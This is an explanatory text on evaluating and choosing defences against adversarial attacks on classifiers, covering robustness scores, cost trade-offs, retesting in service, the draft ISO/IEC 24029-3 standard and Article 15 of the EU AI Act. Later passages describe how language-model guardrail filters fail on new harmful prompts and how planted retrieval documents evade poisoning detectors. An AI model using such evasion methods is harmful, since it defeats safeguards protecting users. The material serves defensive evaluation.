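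MeanSparse, a 2024 method, adds a component to that network, which then scored 75.28% against AutoAttack. An attack that approximated the component's gradient reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the network's score without the component. The same happened on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench lists 42.25% for a network with MeanSparse and 42.66% for the one without it.

The best ImageNet score in Bunzel's data may also be too high. A 2024 MeanSparse network scored 62.12% at a budget of 4 steps, with 78.80% clean accuracy, but this score was measured with AutoAttack alone. If a better attack lowers it by as much as on the other two datasets, the true figure is about 60%.

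Training the record CIFAR-10 network took 10,000 passes through the data. If each pass covered 50,000 images, the size of the original training set, training took about 43 hours at the reported speed on a large cluster of specialised chips. Bartoldson and colleagues found that leading methods use more computing than their level of robustness requires, so future networks may reach similar scores with less.

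### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Bunzel cites a 2019 theoretical analysis in which Tsipras and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy is inherent, not just a result of poor training. For example, suppose a spam filter can use a message's wording, which indicates the right label 99% of the time but can be rewritten by spammers, or the sender's network, which is right 90% of the time and can't be changed by them. A filter that relies on wording is 99% accurate without an attack but fails under one, while a filter that relies on the network is 90% accurate in both cases. If no other evidence is available, no training method can achieve 99% in both. The code model that ignored variable names gave up clean accuracy for robustness in much the same way.

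Newer defences often show the trade-off too. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes an add-on that raised one CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy by 4.99 points, measured as the worst result for each image across several attacks. Clean accuracy fell modestly, which the paper calls a common trade-off.

However, several methods have raised clean and robust accuracy at once. Wu and colleagues did so by using more generated images, a larger network and longer training. They also raised the TRADES setting that gives more weight to resisting attacks from 3 to 6. This lowered clean accuracy from 94.35% to 93.07% and also lowered robust accuracy, from 71.31% to 70.69%. *Generalist++* (2025) combined ordinary and adversarial training on ImageNet. Compared with standard adversarial training, this raised clean accuracy from 64.02% to 65.48% and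 robust accuracy by 0.92 points.

*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for some of the avoidable loss. The network labels some training images correctly, but a change of a tenth of the usual budget can push them over the decision boundary. Using much smaller alterations for these images during training improved clean accuracy and barely affected robustness, while doing the same for the other images greatly reduced robustness. The researchers argue that full-strength alterations of images near the boundary make the boundary needlessly complicated, and they report that a training method based on this idea improves both clean and robust accuracy.

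These results show that earlier robust models gave up more accuracy than necessary. But the comparison is only with other robust models, so it does not show that a model can be made robust without losing accuracy. Even the network by Wu and colleagues is 3.7 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the best undefended network.

There is some reason to expect the gap to keep shrinking for photographs, because people can still recognise the altered images. The evidence for the right label therefore survives the attack, and a better classifier could in principle use it. The prospects are worse for a detector if attackers can freely rewrite its most useful features. Better training cannot restore evidence that the attacker has removed, so the developer would need to find informative features that are hard to change.

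## How do test results decide which defence to use?

Every defence costs something, so an operator cannot choose one from robust accuracy alone. The operator also has to decide which attacks to prepare for, how common they will be and how much harm each kind of error does. Biggio and colleagues set out a procedure in which designers make their assumptions about the attacker before they measure anything:

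1. Define the attack scenario: the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, and the best strategy that follows from them.
2. Model the data under attack: the share of inputs that are harmful, the share of each class that the attacker alters, and what the altered inputs look like.
3. Build the training and test sets from that model.
4. Measure every candidate on those sets, and only then choose.

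In the second step, the inputs $x$ of a class $y$ are a mixture of altered and unaltered ones:

$$p(x \mid y) = p(x \mid y, \text{altered})\,P(\text{altered} \mid y) + p(x \mid y, \text{unaltered})\,P(\text{unaltered} \mid y).$$

To build a test set, a program draws a class at random, then whether the attacker has altered the input, and takes an input from the matching pool. If spammers in the scenario alter 20% of their messages, about one spam message in five comes from the altered pool. A tester can change that share without creating new attacks.

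### Eight spam filters and a fingerprint reader

The comparison of eight spam filters by Biggio and colleagues, described earlier, followed these steps. The filters combined two training methods, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, with vocabularies of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words. The emails were the first 20,000 in TREC 2007, a public collection of 25,220 legitimate and 50,199 spam emails. In the attack scenario, the spammer could change up to a set number of words in every spam email, starting with those with the largest weights, but could not change legitimate emails.

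Blocking legitimate mail does more harm than missing spam, so the researchers measured the area under the curve of detection rate against false alarm rate only for false alarm rates up to 10%. The eight filters scored almost the same on unaltered mail. Under attack, logistic regression with 20,000 words did best at every number of changed words, so a designer could choose it without giving up any performance on unaltered mail.

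The advantage is limited, though, because all eight filters failed completely after 30 to 50 changed words. The choice of filter therefore matters only against a spammer who is limited to fewer changes, such as 15.

The same procedure can test an assumption behind a design. Some systems identify people by fingerprint and face together, and many designers believed that an impostor would have to fake both. Biggio and colleagues checked this with similarity scores from 517 people. The system they simulated calculates how much more likely each pair of scores is for the genuine user than for an impostor, and accepts the person if this ratio is above a threshold. To simulate a perfect fake of one trait, they replaced the impostor's score for that trait with the genuine user's score. They set the threshold so that the system accepted 90% of genuine users.

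| What the impostor fakes | Impostors accepted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1% |
| The face | About 10% |
| The fingerprint | About 70% |

Faking one trait is often enough because strong evidence from one can outweigh weak evidence from the other. If the fingerprint score is 1,000 times more likely to come from the genuine user and the face score is 20 times more likely to come from an impostor, the combined evidence still favours the genuine user by 50 to 1. Given these results, a designer would look for a way to detect fakes, such as a check that the finger is alive, or require a minimum score on each trait. Fakes are rarely perfect in practice, so 70% is probably too pessimistic, but even a much lower figure would be far above 0.1%.

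Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure gives only general guidance on how to simulate attacks, and that its results depend on the data. Later researchers have filled in some of the steps. *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, a white paper by Brink, van Stijn and colleagues from the Dutch research organisation TNO, lists which defences address which kinds of attack and at what stage of development, although they did not test the defences. Scionis and colleagues measured robustness as a curve over a range of attack strengths instead of at a single strength. Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, found that common robustness metrics are poor predictors of performance under real attacks. Meyers also added computing requirements to the comparison and developed a measure for rejecting weak designs early.

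### Two baselines that rule out candidates

*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) compares every defence with the undefended classifier and with a classifier that uses no information the attacker can change. A defence that is no more robust than the undefended classifier is not worth using, because the undefended classifier is at least as accurate. A defence that is less accurate than the second classifier is not worth using either, because no attack within the threat model can affect that classifier.

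The second comparison can quickly show which defence to use. On TwitterBot, one of the paper's three datasets, the classifier without changeable inputs was almost as accurate as the undefended one, so other defences could improve on it very little.

For code2vec, the network that suggests names for pieces of code, the comparison also rules out ordinary training followed by one round on altered code. Training without variable names was more accurate and fully resisted both attacks. Full adversarial training was the most accurate of the three, so it remains a candidate for users who can tolerate some successful attacks.

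### Matching the remedy to the failure

A low score shows that a classifier fails, but the remedy depends on how it fails. The table lists some common patterns of failure, with a further test for each remedy.

| What the attacks reveal | Remedies to try | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| Only one kind of change works | Remove that change from inputs, or train on it | Try related changes |
| Attacks work only with full knowledge of the model | Keep the model and its scores private; limit queries | Attack through a substitute model |
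| Successful samples score close to the threshold | Move the threshold, or have people review borderline inputs | Let the attack continue after its first success |
| Successful samples are unlike any training data | Reject unfamiliar inputs | Attack the rejection rule as well |
| Successful samples have the same features as legitimate inputs | Find new features | Check whether attackers can change those too |

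The BERT spam filter fits the first pattern because it withstood typing errors but not look-alike letters. Its developers would do better to convert these letters to ordinary ones, or train the filter on them, than to switch to a larger model.

Brink and colleagues warn that hiding a model's gradients does not help against an attacker who has the model, and that an attacker without it may be able to train a substitute. When an attack needs full knowledge of the model, the tester can measure how much secrecy helps by running the attack with the real model and then through a substitute. If it succeeds 80% of the time with the real model, secrecy adds very little when the substitute gives 75%, but is worth protecting when the substitute gives only 10%.

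Failures near the threshold are easy to misread, because many attacks stop as soon as they succeed and so leave their samples just past the threshold, wherever it is set. Suppose a filter flags messages scoring above 0.50 and an attack stops at 0.49. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 may not solve the problem, since the attacker may make one more change. The tester should push each message's score as low as the threat model allows. If most messages cannot go below 0.40, a threshold just under that will catch them, and the tester can then check how many false alarms it causes. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting how clean accuracy falls as a system rejects more inputs, which also helps in choosing a threshold.

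*Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) chooses detection thresholds by accounting for how an attacker would respond. A more sensitive threshold detects intrusions sooner but raises more false alarms. For a given limit on the damage any attack may do, the paper's algorithm finds the thresholds that stay within that limit with the least loss from false alarms. It then searches for the damage limit that minimises total loss when the attacker makes the best possible response.

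The last two patterns in the table come from studies of where altered inputs fall relative to the training data. *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* (2017) tested the object recognition of iCub, a humanoid robot. Some altered images landed in "blind spots", far from anything in the training data, and a classifier that rejects unfamiliar inputs could catch them. The classifier could not distinguish others from ordinary images of the wrong object, so rejection cannot catch them. The developers would have to retrain the underlying network that turns images into features.

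*Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* (2017) makes a similar distinction for malicious Flash files. Its detector counts 14 kinds of element in a file and the uses of 4,724 standard functions, and the simulated attacker may add these but not remove any. Retraining can help when altered malware still differs from legitimate files in these counts. If the counts match, no classifier can use them to separate the two, so the developer needs other features.

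A defence can also change how successful attacks work. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) found that altered images fool an ordinary network by producing features unlike those of any normal image. It also found that after adversarial training, the images that still succeed have features that resemble normal ones, so detection methods that work on undefended networks fail. This may not be true of all detectors, since the layer-based detector of Yun and colleagues improved the scores of adversarially trained networks. But a developer who adds adversarial training to a system with a detector should test the detector again.

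### When is a defence worth its lost accuracy?

Suppose an undefended model correctly labels 96% of unaltered inputs and 10% of attacked inputs, and a defended model correctly labels 88% and 60%. If a share $q$ of inputs is attacked, overall accuracy is $96 - 86q$ per cent for the undefended model and $88 - 28q$ per cent for the defended one.

| Share of inputs attacked | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
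| 0% | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| 5% | 91.7% | 86.6% |
| 13.8% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 30% | 70.2% | 79.6% |

Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, give a general formula for the break-even point. If the defence lowers clean accuracy by $\Delta_{\text{acc}}$ and raises accuracy under attack by $\Delta_{\text{rob}}$, it is better on average when

$$q > \frac{\Delta_{\text{acc}}}{\Delta_{\text{acc}} + \Delta_{\text{rob}}} = \frac{8}{8 + 50} \approx 13.8\%.$$

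Based on published results for CIFAR-10, one well-known form of adversarial training was worthwhile only if attackers altered more than about 17% of images. A form that needs less computation became worthwhile at about 10%. A mild version of it was the best choice from there to about 30%, and a stronger version was best above that. Two other versions were never the best choice.

These figures are now out of date because robust models have improved. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the best undefended network scores 99.50% and the most robust one scores 95.76%. Under attack, the robust network scores 74.97%. If the undefended network gets every attacked image wrong, the two networks are equally accurate overall when 3.74 / (3.74 + 74.97), or about 4.8%, of images are attacked.

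Even that is a high rate of attack for many services. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies should not build robust models. In their example, an ordinary model is 95% accurate on ordinary inputs, and 1% of inputs are attacks, all of which fool it. A robust model then has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. This figure favours the defence because it assumes the robust model is as accurate on attacked inputs as on ordinary ones. If the robust model labels only 60% of attacked inputs correctly, it needs about 94.4% accuracy on the rest.

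Raff and colleagues also count the cost of building the defence, and report that robust training can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training. Suppose a defence costs an extra $100,000 and the classifier will handle ten million inputs, or one cent per input. If the defence prevents 2.75 more errors than it causes per 100 inputs, it pays for itself only if an average error costs more than about 36 cents.

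They also argue that changing other parts of a system is often cheaper than making the model robust. This seems right as a default for a company with few attackers. It is less convincing for spam filters and malware scanners, which exist because people are attacking.

### Replacing accuracy with costs

The break-even formula treats all errors as equally bad, but Raff and colleagues point out that errors caused by attackers can be far more expensive. When a bank's model wrongly approves an ordinary loan, the borrower may still repay or a court may recover the money, whereas a fraudster may already have moved it abroad.

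In the example above, if an error on an attacked input costs $k$ times as much as an ordinary error, the break-even point becomes

$$q = \frac{8}{8 + 50k}.$$

It falls from 13.8% to 1.6% if $k$ is 10, and to 0.16% if $k$ is 100. However, Carlini and colleagues note that when attacks are very unlikely and the errors they cause do little harm, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable.

For a detector, the operator needs separate costs for misses and false alarms. *Intrusion Detection Using Cost-Sensitive Classification* (2008) gives the expected cost per input. In the notation used earlier, where $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are harmful, $d$ the detection rate and $a$ the false alarm rate, it is

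$$c_{\text{miss}}\,\pi(1-d) + c_{\text{false}}\,(1-\pi)a.$$

The detector discussed earlier receives one million inputs a day, 1% of them harmful. Its operator is considering a defence with the following hypothetical results.

| | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per day | 990 | 2,970 |
| Misses per day, no attack | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Misses per day, all harmful inputs altered | 7,000 | 3,500 |

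Without an attack, the defence adds 1,980 false alarms and 500 misses a day. When attackers alter every harmful input, it adds the same number of false alarms but prevents 3,500 misses a day. The attack rate at which the defence breaks even depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | The defence pays once attackers alter |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Never |
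| 1 | 62% of harmful inputs |
| 10 | 17% of harmful inputs |
| 100 | 13% of harmful inputs |

These percentages are shares of harmful inputs. Attacked inputs can never exceed 1% of all inputs here, so an operator who waited for attacks to reach 13.8% of all inputs would never adopt any defence.

Comparing costs can also show that a large technical improvement is worth little. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) simulated several ways of detecting intrusions, with 0, 4, 8 or 12 attacks. Having no detector cost nothing without attacks and an enormous amount with them. One detector found attacks six times faster than another but used more data, and in the scenario with 12 attacks it cost $12,260, less than 1% below the slower detector's $12,340.

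### Attackers respond to the choice

All these calculations need an estimate of how many inputs attackers will alter, and that number can depend on the defence. Samsinger and colleagues model the attacker as someone who attacks whenever it is profitable. If an attempt costs $O$, a success earns $R_+$ and a failure costs a further $R_-$, attacking pays when the success rate exceeds

$$\frac{O + R_-}{R_+ + R_-}.$$

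Failed attempts usually go unpunished and cost attackers almost nothing, so this threshold is close to zero. A rational attacker then alters every input within reach, even if the defence stops most of the attacks. The share of inputs attacked therefore equals the share that attackers control, which the operator can seldom measure. Samsinger and colleagues suggest that this share may be as low as 1%.

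If attempts are expensive, a defence may deter attackers altogether. Suppose a successful attack earns $1 and each attempt costs 50 cents, with no further penalty for failure. The undefended model in the example lets 90% of attacks through, so each attempt earns 40 cents on average. The defended model lets 40% through, so each attempt loses 10 cents on average, and a rational attacker gives up. The operator then sees no attacks and might conclude that the defence isn't worth losing 8 points of clean accuracy, but removing it would make attacks profitable again.

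Past attack rates are therefore weak evidence of the rate after a change of defence. An operator can still compare costs with and without the defence over a range of attack rates. If the defended detector costs less at every plausible rate, the operator doesn't need to know the exact rate. If the cheaper option depends on the rate, making attacks less profitable, for example by charging for queries or closing attackers' accounts, may be more useful than estimating the rate more precisely.

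### Choosing a defence for each input

An operator might run several defences and pick one for each input. Chen, Gungor and colleagues (2025) did this in *SAGE* for systems that detect attacks on networks of connected devices. They trained ten defences and created altered traffic with nine attack methods. For each altered input in the training set, they recorded which defence worked best, then trained a second classifier to predict the best defence from the input alone.

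Training used one attack strength, and testing used three others. The table gives macro F1 across the nine attacks. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all traffic categories. "Best in hindsight" means picking the most successful defence for each input after seeing the results, which no real system can do.

| Dataset | No defence | Best single defence | SAGE | Best in hindsight | SAGE, three attacks withheld |
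|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 35.8 | 76.2 | 85.0 | 93.4 | 79.5 |
| WUSTL-IIoT | 30.2 | 59.5 | 61.4 | 83.3 | 57.8 |
| X-IIoTID | 18.0 | 80.3 | 84.9 | 95.9 | 80.9 |
| Edge-IIoTset | 70.6 | 79.7 | 82.6 | 86.5 | 81.4 |

SAGE beat the best single defence on all four datasets, by 2 to 9 points, and needed only about a millisecond per input. The paper's headline improvement of 201% is misleading because it averages the percentage gains for each attack on WUSTL-IIoT, and nearly all of it comes from one attack, DeepFool, where the score rose from 2.1 to 40.5. SAGE did worse than the single defence on five of the nine attacks in that dataset.

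For the last column, Chen and colleagues withheld three attack methods from training and then tested on all nine. The average scores fell by only 1 to 6 points, which they interpret as robustness to unknown attacks. But six of the nine attacks had been used in training, and scores on the withheld ones could fall sharply. With DeepFool withheld, the WUSTL-IIoT score against it fell from 36.2 to 1.0, slightly below the 1.4 of a network with no defence. On Edge-IIoTset, withholding CaFA cut the score against it from 70.5 to 31.1, compared with 30.0 for no defence and 55.2 for the best single defence. An attacker with a new method will use it every time, so the score on the withheld attack is a better guide than the average.

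The selector also gives attackers a new target. Someone who knows how it works could alter an input so that the selector sends it to the weakest of the ten defences. Chen and colleagues did not test this attack, and an operator should test it before relying on such a system.

### Choosing by a benchmark

A defence may score highest in a comparison because its developers tuned it to the test. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compares ten filters that block harmful requests to language models. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on prompts from public collections to 33.8% on 145 prompts written for the study. The gap for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was only 6.5 percentage points.

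Young suspects that some filters were trained on the public prompts. The new prompts may also have been harder, since many disguised harmful requests as business or research questions, and 145 is a small sample. Young recommends judging filters mainly by how well they generalise. Accuracy on new prompts measures this better than the gap does, because a filter that scored 30% on both sets would have no gap.

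A test set can also contain an accidental clue. Many systems let a language model look up documents before it answers, and attackers can plant documents containing false answers. Filters designed to remove these documents often do very well in tests. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, found that a popular attack program begins every planted document with the exact question the attacker is targeting. They deleted that question and changed nothing else. The system still retrieved 93% of the documents, but the share that a filter called RAGuard missed rose from 19.1% to 76.3%.

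Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations. At least eight used documents with this clue, and five had a different one, such as unusual length or repeated text. In one evaluation, counting words separated planted from genuine documents almost perfectly. Before comparing defences, a tester can run a few simple rules like this on the test set. If one does as well as the defences, the test set cannot show which defence is better.

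The two researchers also found that 12 of the 21 evaluations gave no false alarm rate at the threshold in use. This matters because a detector can still rank harmful inputs above legitimate ones after its threshold stops working. When they padded planted medical documents with shuffled words, their own detector's ranking score (the chance that a planted document scores higher than a genuine one) was still 95.3%. At its original threshold, the detector missed 98.6% of the planted documents, which the ranking score alone would not have shown. Resetting the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate reduced the miss rate to 32.1%.

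Some overfitting happens even if nobody tunes anything. If ten defences all have a true robust accuracy of 60%, and each is tested on its own sample of 1,000 inputs, the highest score will be about 62.4% on average, purely by chance. The operator should therefore test the highest-scoring defence again on new inputs and use the new score in the cost calculation.

Testing on new inputs does not help if the attacks are the same ones that the developers prepared for. Operators therefore usually choose and tune defences with one group of attacks, then test the shortlisted defences with another. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* applies the same idea to the attacker's motives. In some of its tests, a defence trained on attackers with a fixed budget faces attackers who weigh the cost of each change against what they stand to gain. Other tests reverse the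 two kinds of attacker.

The held-back attacks have to differ in kind from the attacks used earlier. In the SAGE tests, two of the nine methods, BIM and PGD, gave identical scores on every dataset, so training on one and holding back the other would have revealed nothing new. For a spam filter, a tester could choose between candidates using misspellings and added words, and hold back paraphrases and look-alike letters. The finalist still needs to be tested with an adaptive attack. Once an operator has rejected a candidate because of a held-back attack, developers will start preparing for that attack, so the next comparison needs a new one.

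## When must a detector in service be tested again?

A robust accuracy score measures one version of a detector on one set of inputs under one set of attacks. All three can change once the detector is in service. Attackers look for ways around the defence, legitimate inputs drift, and developers retrain the model or move it to other hardware. The table lists the tests needed after each change.

| What has changed | What to test |
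|---|---|
| Someone publishes or uses a new kind of attack | The new attack, and after any retraining the old ones too |
| Legitimate inputs look different | The false alarm rate, then robust accuracy at the corrected threshold |
| Developers have retrained the model | Clean accuracy, false alarms and every attack |
| The same model runs on new hardware or software | The installed version, with old adverse samples and a fresh attack |
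| Nothing that the operator knows of | Recent inputs, at regular intervals |

### What a new attack does to an old score

In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues simulated a defender who learns of new attacks one at a time. They trained a network to resist ℓ2 changes to CIFAR-10 images, then introduced StAdv, an attack that slightly distorts the shapes in an image instead of changing each colour value separately. The table gives the share of images that each version of the network labelled correctly. "Both" counts an image only if the network labels it correctly under both attacks.

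| Version | Unaltered | ℓ2 | StAdv | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against ℓ2 | 91.2% | 69.7% | 2.1% | At most 2.1% |
| Then retrained on StAdv alone | 80.9% | 45.5% | 54.5% | 41.1% |
| Or retrained on the worse attack for each image | 83.7% | 57.1% | 58.7% | 51.3% |
| Trained against ℓ2 with a penalty | 89.4% | 69.8% | 48.2% | 31.3% to 48.2% |
| Then retrained on StAdv alone with the penalty | 87.2% | 62.2% | 61.5% | 55.0% |

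A tester who kept repeating the ℓ2 attack on the first network would measure 69.7% accuracy every time and see no problem, while an attacker using StAdv could fool it on nearly every image. Retraining on StAdv made the network much more accurate against that attack but lowered its accuracy against ℓ2 by 24 points. A further update on ℓ∞ changes alone then reduced its accuracy against StAdv from 54.5% to 11.2%. Developers therefore need to repeat the old attacks after every update.

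The penalty discourages the network from changing its scores much when an attacker alters the image. If $h(x)$ is the list of scores for an image, training minimises the usual loss plus

$$\lambda \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{x' \in A(x_i)}\|h(x') - h(x_i)\|_2,$$

where $m$ is the number of training images and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Dai and colleagues proved that the difference in average loss between two attacks is limited by how far each can move the scores, plus a sampling term. Training can only reduce the movement that known attacks cause, however, so protection against an unknown attack depends on whether the benefit carries over.

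It did carry over to StAdv, but the 48.2% deserves some caution. The researchers used AutoAttack for ℓ2 but only a 20-step search for StAdv, and the penalty resembles the one in TRADES, which can mask gradients. A stronger search might therefore find more errors.

Updating a network takes much less time than training it again from scratch. Initial training with the penalty, plus three updates to cover four attacks in all, took 26.9 hours, and the network then classified 34.9% of images correctly under all four attacks. Training from scratch on the worst of the four attacks for each image took 61.1 hours and reached 37.4%. Training from scratch also gave better results on the study's two other datasets.

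Because updates take time, the researchers use a target called continual adaptive robustness, which includes a grace period. The operator sets a normal limit on the error rate under all known attacks, and a looser limit that applies for a fixed time after a new attack appears. Suppose the limits are 50% and 70%, and the grace period is a week. When StAdv appears, the first network's error rate is at least 97.9%, which exceeds even the looser limit. The network trained with the penalty has an error rate between 51.8% and 68.7%, so it can stay in service for the week. Retraining then reduces the error rate to 45.0%, within the normal limit.

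All the attacks in this experiment already existed, and the researchers chose their order. The results therefore show how much a new attack can lower a detector's accuracy, but not how often new attacks appear. Talluri writes that no academic laboratory runs long-term field studies of changing attacks at scale, so there is little evidence on how long a test score usually stays valid.

### Drift, new hardware and new test software

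A robustness score can become obsolete even if attackers do nothing new, because the inputs from ordinary users can change. The detector that Yun and colleagues tested, for example, raised far more false alarms on pixelated photographs than on ordinary ones. If users started sending pixelated photographs, the operator would have to raise the threshold to limit false alarms. The detector would then miss more altered images, so the robust accuracy measured at the old threshold would no longer apply.

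Moving a model to new hardware can have a similar effect, because developers often store its numbers less precisely to save memory. Suppose a filter flags messages that score above 0.500, and an attacker can lower one spam message's score to 0.5003 but no further, so the filter still flags it. If a phone rounds scores to three decimal places, the same message scores 0.500 and gets through. Few ordinary messages score so close to the threshold, but attacks push messages towards it, so robust accuracy can fall while clean accuracy stays the same.

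A new gradient attack on a detector's phone version might miss weaknesses in the detector, because rounding can make gradients useless. The tester should also try samples built against the original version.

Sometimes the score changes only because the tester has switched attack software. Cinà and colleagues found that the same attack can be much stronger in one library than in another. Suppose a detector scored 60% at launch with one library and scores 52% today with another. The tester should run the new library on the launch version too. If that version also scores 52%, the original score was too high and the detector has not become weaker.

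### The life-cycle rules in the draft ISO standard

The December 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 sets out robustness checks for a neural network from planning to retirement. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

| Stage | Main rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | State what the network must withstand; set thresholds and justify them | Required, though thresholds may wait until design |
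| Design and development | Set missing thresholds from a baseline test; add thresholds for new risks | Required |
| Verification and validation | Test each part of the intended use against its threshold, and test meaningful combinations of disturbances | Required |
| Deployment | Check that new hardware or software does not break the thresholds | Recommended |
| Operation | Regularly collect data representative of actual use and test against the same thresholds | Required |
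| Re-evaluation, if planned | Repeat the original tests and document what has changed | Required |
| Retirement | Make a final assessment, which can inform the design of a successor | Recommended |

If a network keeps learning in service, the assessor must test each updated version on both the new and the previous kind of data. This rule is sensible because the networks in the experiment by Dai and colleagues quickly forgot earlier attacks. Keeping the same thresholds also prevents an operator from quietly lowering the standard, although a threshold on the performance drop still has the weakness discussed earlier.

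The rules for operation mainly cover changes in data and do not explicitly require tests with new attack methods. An operator could follow them by running the same ℓ2 attack every month on fresh photographs and never discover the weakness to StAdv. The draft does require organisations to identify risks that can arise during use, which gives a careful operator a reason to add new attacks.

The operator must choose the frequency of regular tests according to risk. The draft adds only that high-risk applications need more frequent ones. A simple calculation can turn this into a number. Suppose each test costs $c$, new weaknesses appear at a rate of $r$ per day, and each causes damage of $h$ per day until a test finds it. With a test every $T$ days, a weakness goes unnoticed for $T/2$ days on average, so the cost per day is

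$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{rhT}{2}, \qquad \text{which is lowest when} \qquad T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{rh}}.$$

If a test costs $5,000, two weaknesses appear a year and each costs $1,000 a day, the best interval is about 43 days. If each weakness costs $100,000 a day, it is about 4 days. These figures assume that every test finds every weakness and that developers fix it at once. The rate $r$ is also largely a guess, but because the formula takes a square root, an error of a factor of four in $r$ changes the interval by only a factor of two.

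### Does publishing the results help attackers?

Customers may want to see test results, but attackers can read them too. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) studied what an attacker gains from learning whether a model is defended. The attacker cannot query the model, so they build altered images against a substitute and submit each image once. The study covered nine attacks and 181 image classifiers, including the substitutes. The table gives average error rates on CIFAR-10 when the defended substitute is the one with median robustness.

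| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 6.0% | 12.3% |
| Attack built on an undefended substitute | 77.4% | 14.8% |
| Attack built on a defended substitute | 26.8% | 21.3% |

Attacks generally worked better when the substitute matched the target, so it helps an attacker to know whether the target is defended. How much this helps depends on what the attacker would otherwise assume. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack from an undefended substitute caused a 16.9% error rate, and the best from a defended substitute caused 29.5%. Keeping the defence secret therefore lowers the error rate by about 12.6 percentage points if the attacker wrongly assumes there is none.

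It is worth far less against an attacker who expects one. Fenaux and colleagues modelled this as a game in which the operator may secretly switch between defended and undefended models. For one attack on ImageNet, the error rates were:

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended substitute | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended substitute | 34.84% | 36.41% |

An operator who openly uses a defended model gets 36.41% errors, because the attacker picks a defended substitute. An operator who secretly uses an undefended model for a share $q$ of inputs can make both substitutes equally effective:

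$$58.16q + 30.01(1-q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1-q).$$

This gives $q$ = 21.5% and an error rate of 36.07%, so disclosure raises the error rate by 0.34 points. Disclosure raised the error rate in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by at most 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, disclosure did not raise the error rate on CIFAR-10 and raised it by 0.18 points on ImageNet.

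The researchers conclude that transparency can conflict with security. Their figures suggest the conflict is minor for this one fact, since few operators would leave a fifth of their inputs undefended to gain a third of a point. An attacker who could resubmit images would also reduce the benefit of switching.

The study did not test what happens when an operator discloses how a defence works. That could help an attacker more, because adaptive attacks rely on such details. But if the tester assumed a fully informed attacker, as Carlini and colleagues advise, the published score already reflects that knowledge.

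An operator can therefore reasonably publish the threat model, the attacks and their software, robust accuracy and the false alarm rate. The operator should also include the detector's version and the test date, so that readers can tell whether the score still applies. Working adverse samples and replaceable secrets, such as random seeds, should stay private, and specific weaknesses should too until developers have fixed them. For example, spammers who read that a filter misses most messages with look-alike letters would know how to evade it.

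### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life cycle. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. They must also take measures against cyber-attacks, including adversarial examples and poisoning.

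The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring and safety components in critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. An ordinary spam filter is unlikely to count as high-risk.

Article 15 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, set two new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring.
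- 2 August 2028 for products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts.

According to the regulation, the delay is due to the late arrival of standards and national authorities. But the dates are fixed, as The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out, so they will not move automatically if the standards are late again.

These rules apply to systems placed on the market before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A detector sold to private companies in 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 15 for years while attacks on it improve. Neither the amended article nor its recital specifies whether retraining against a new attack is a significant change. If it is, some providers may hesitate to update an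 old detector.

No standard appears to fix a test method or a pass mark for Article 15. Recital 74 of the Act, quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), makes the appropriate level depend on the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, so a level that is appropriate at launch may not remain so. Article 15(2), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 15 Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods but sets none itself. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) finds such general wording consistent with a law that covers all kinds of AI, but argues that detailed standards must accompany it. The ISO draft would not fill this gap, because it only suggests attacks and leaves each organisation to set its own thresholds.

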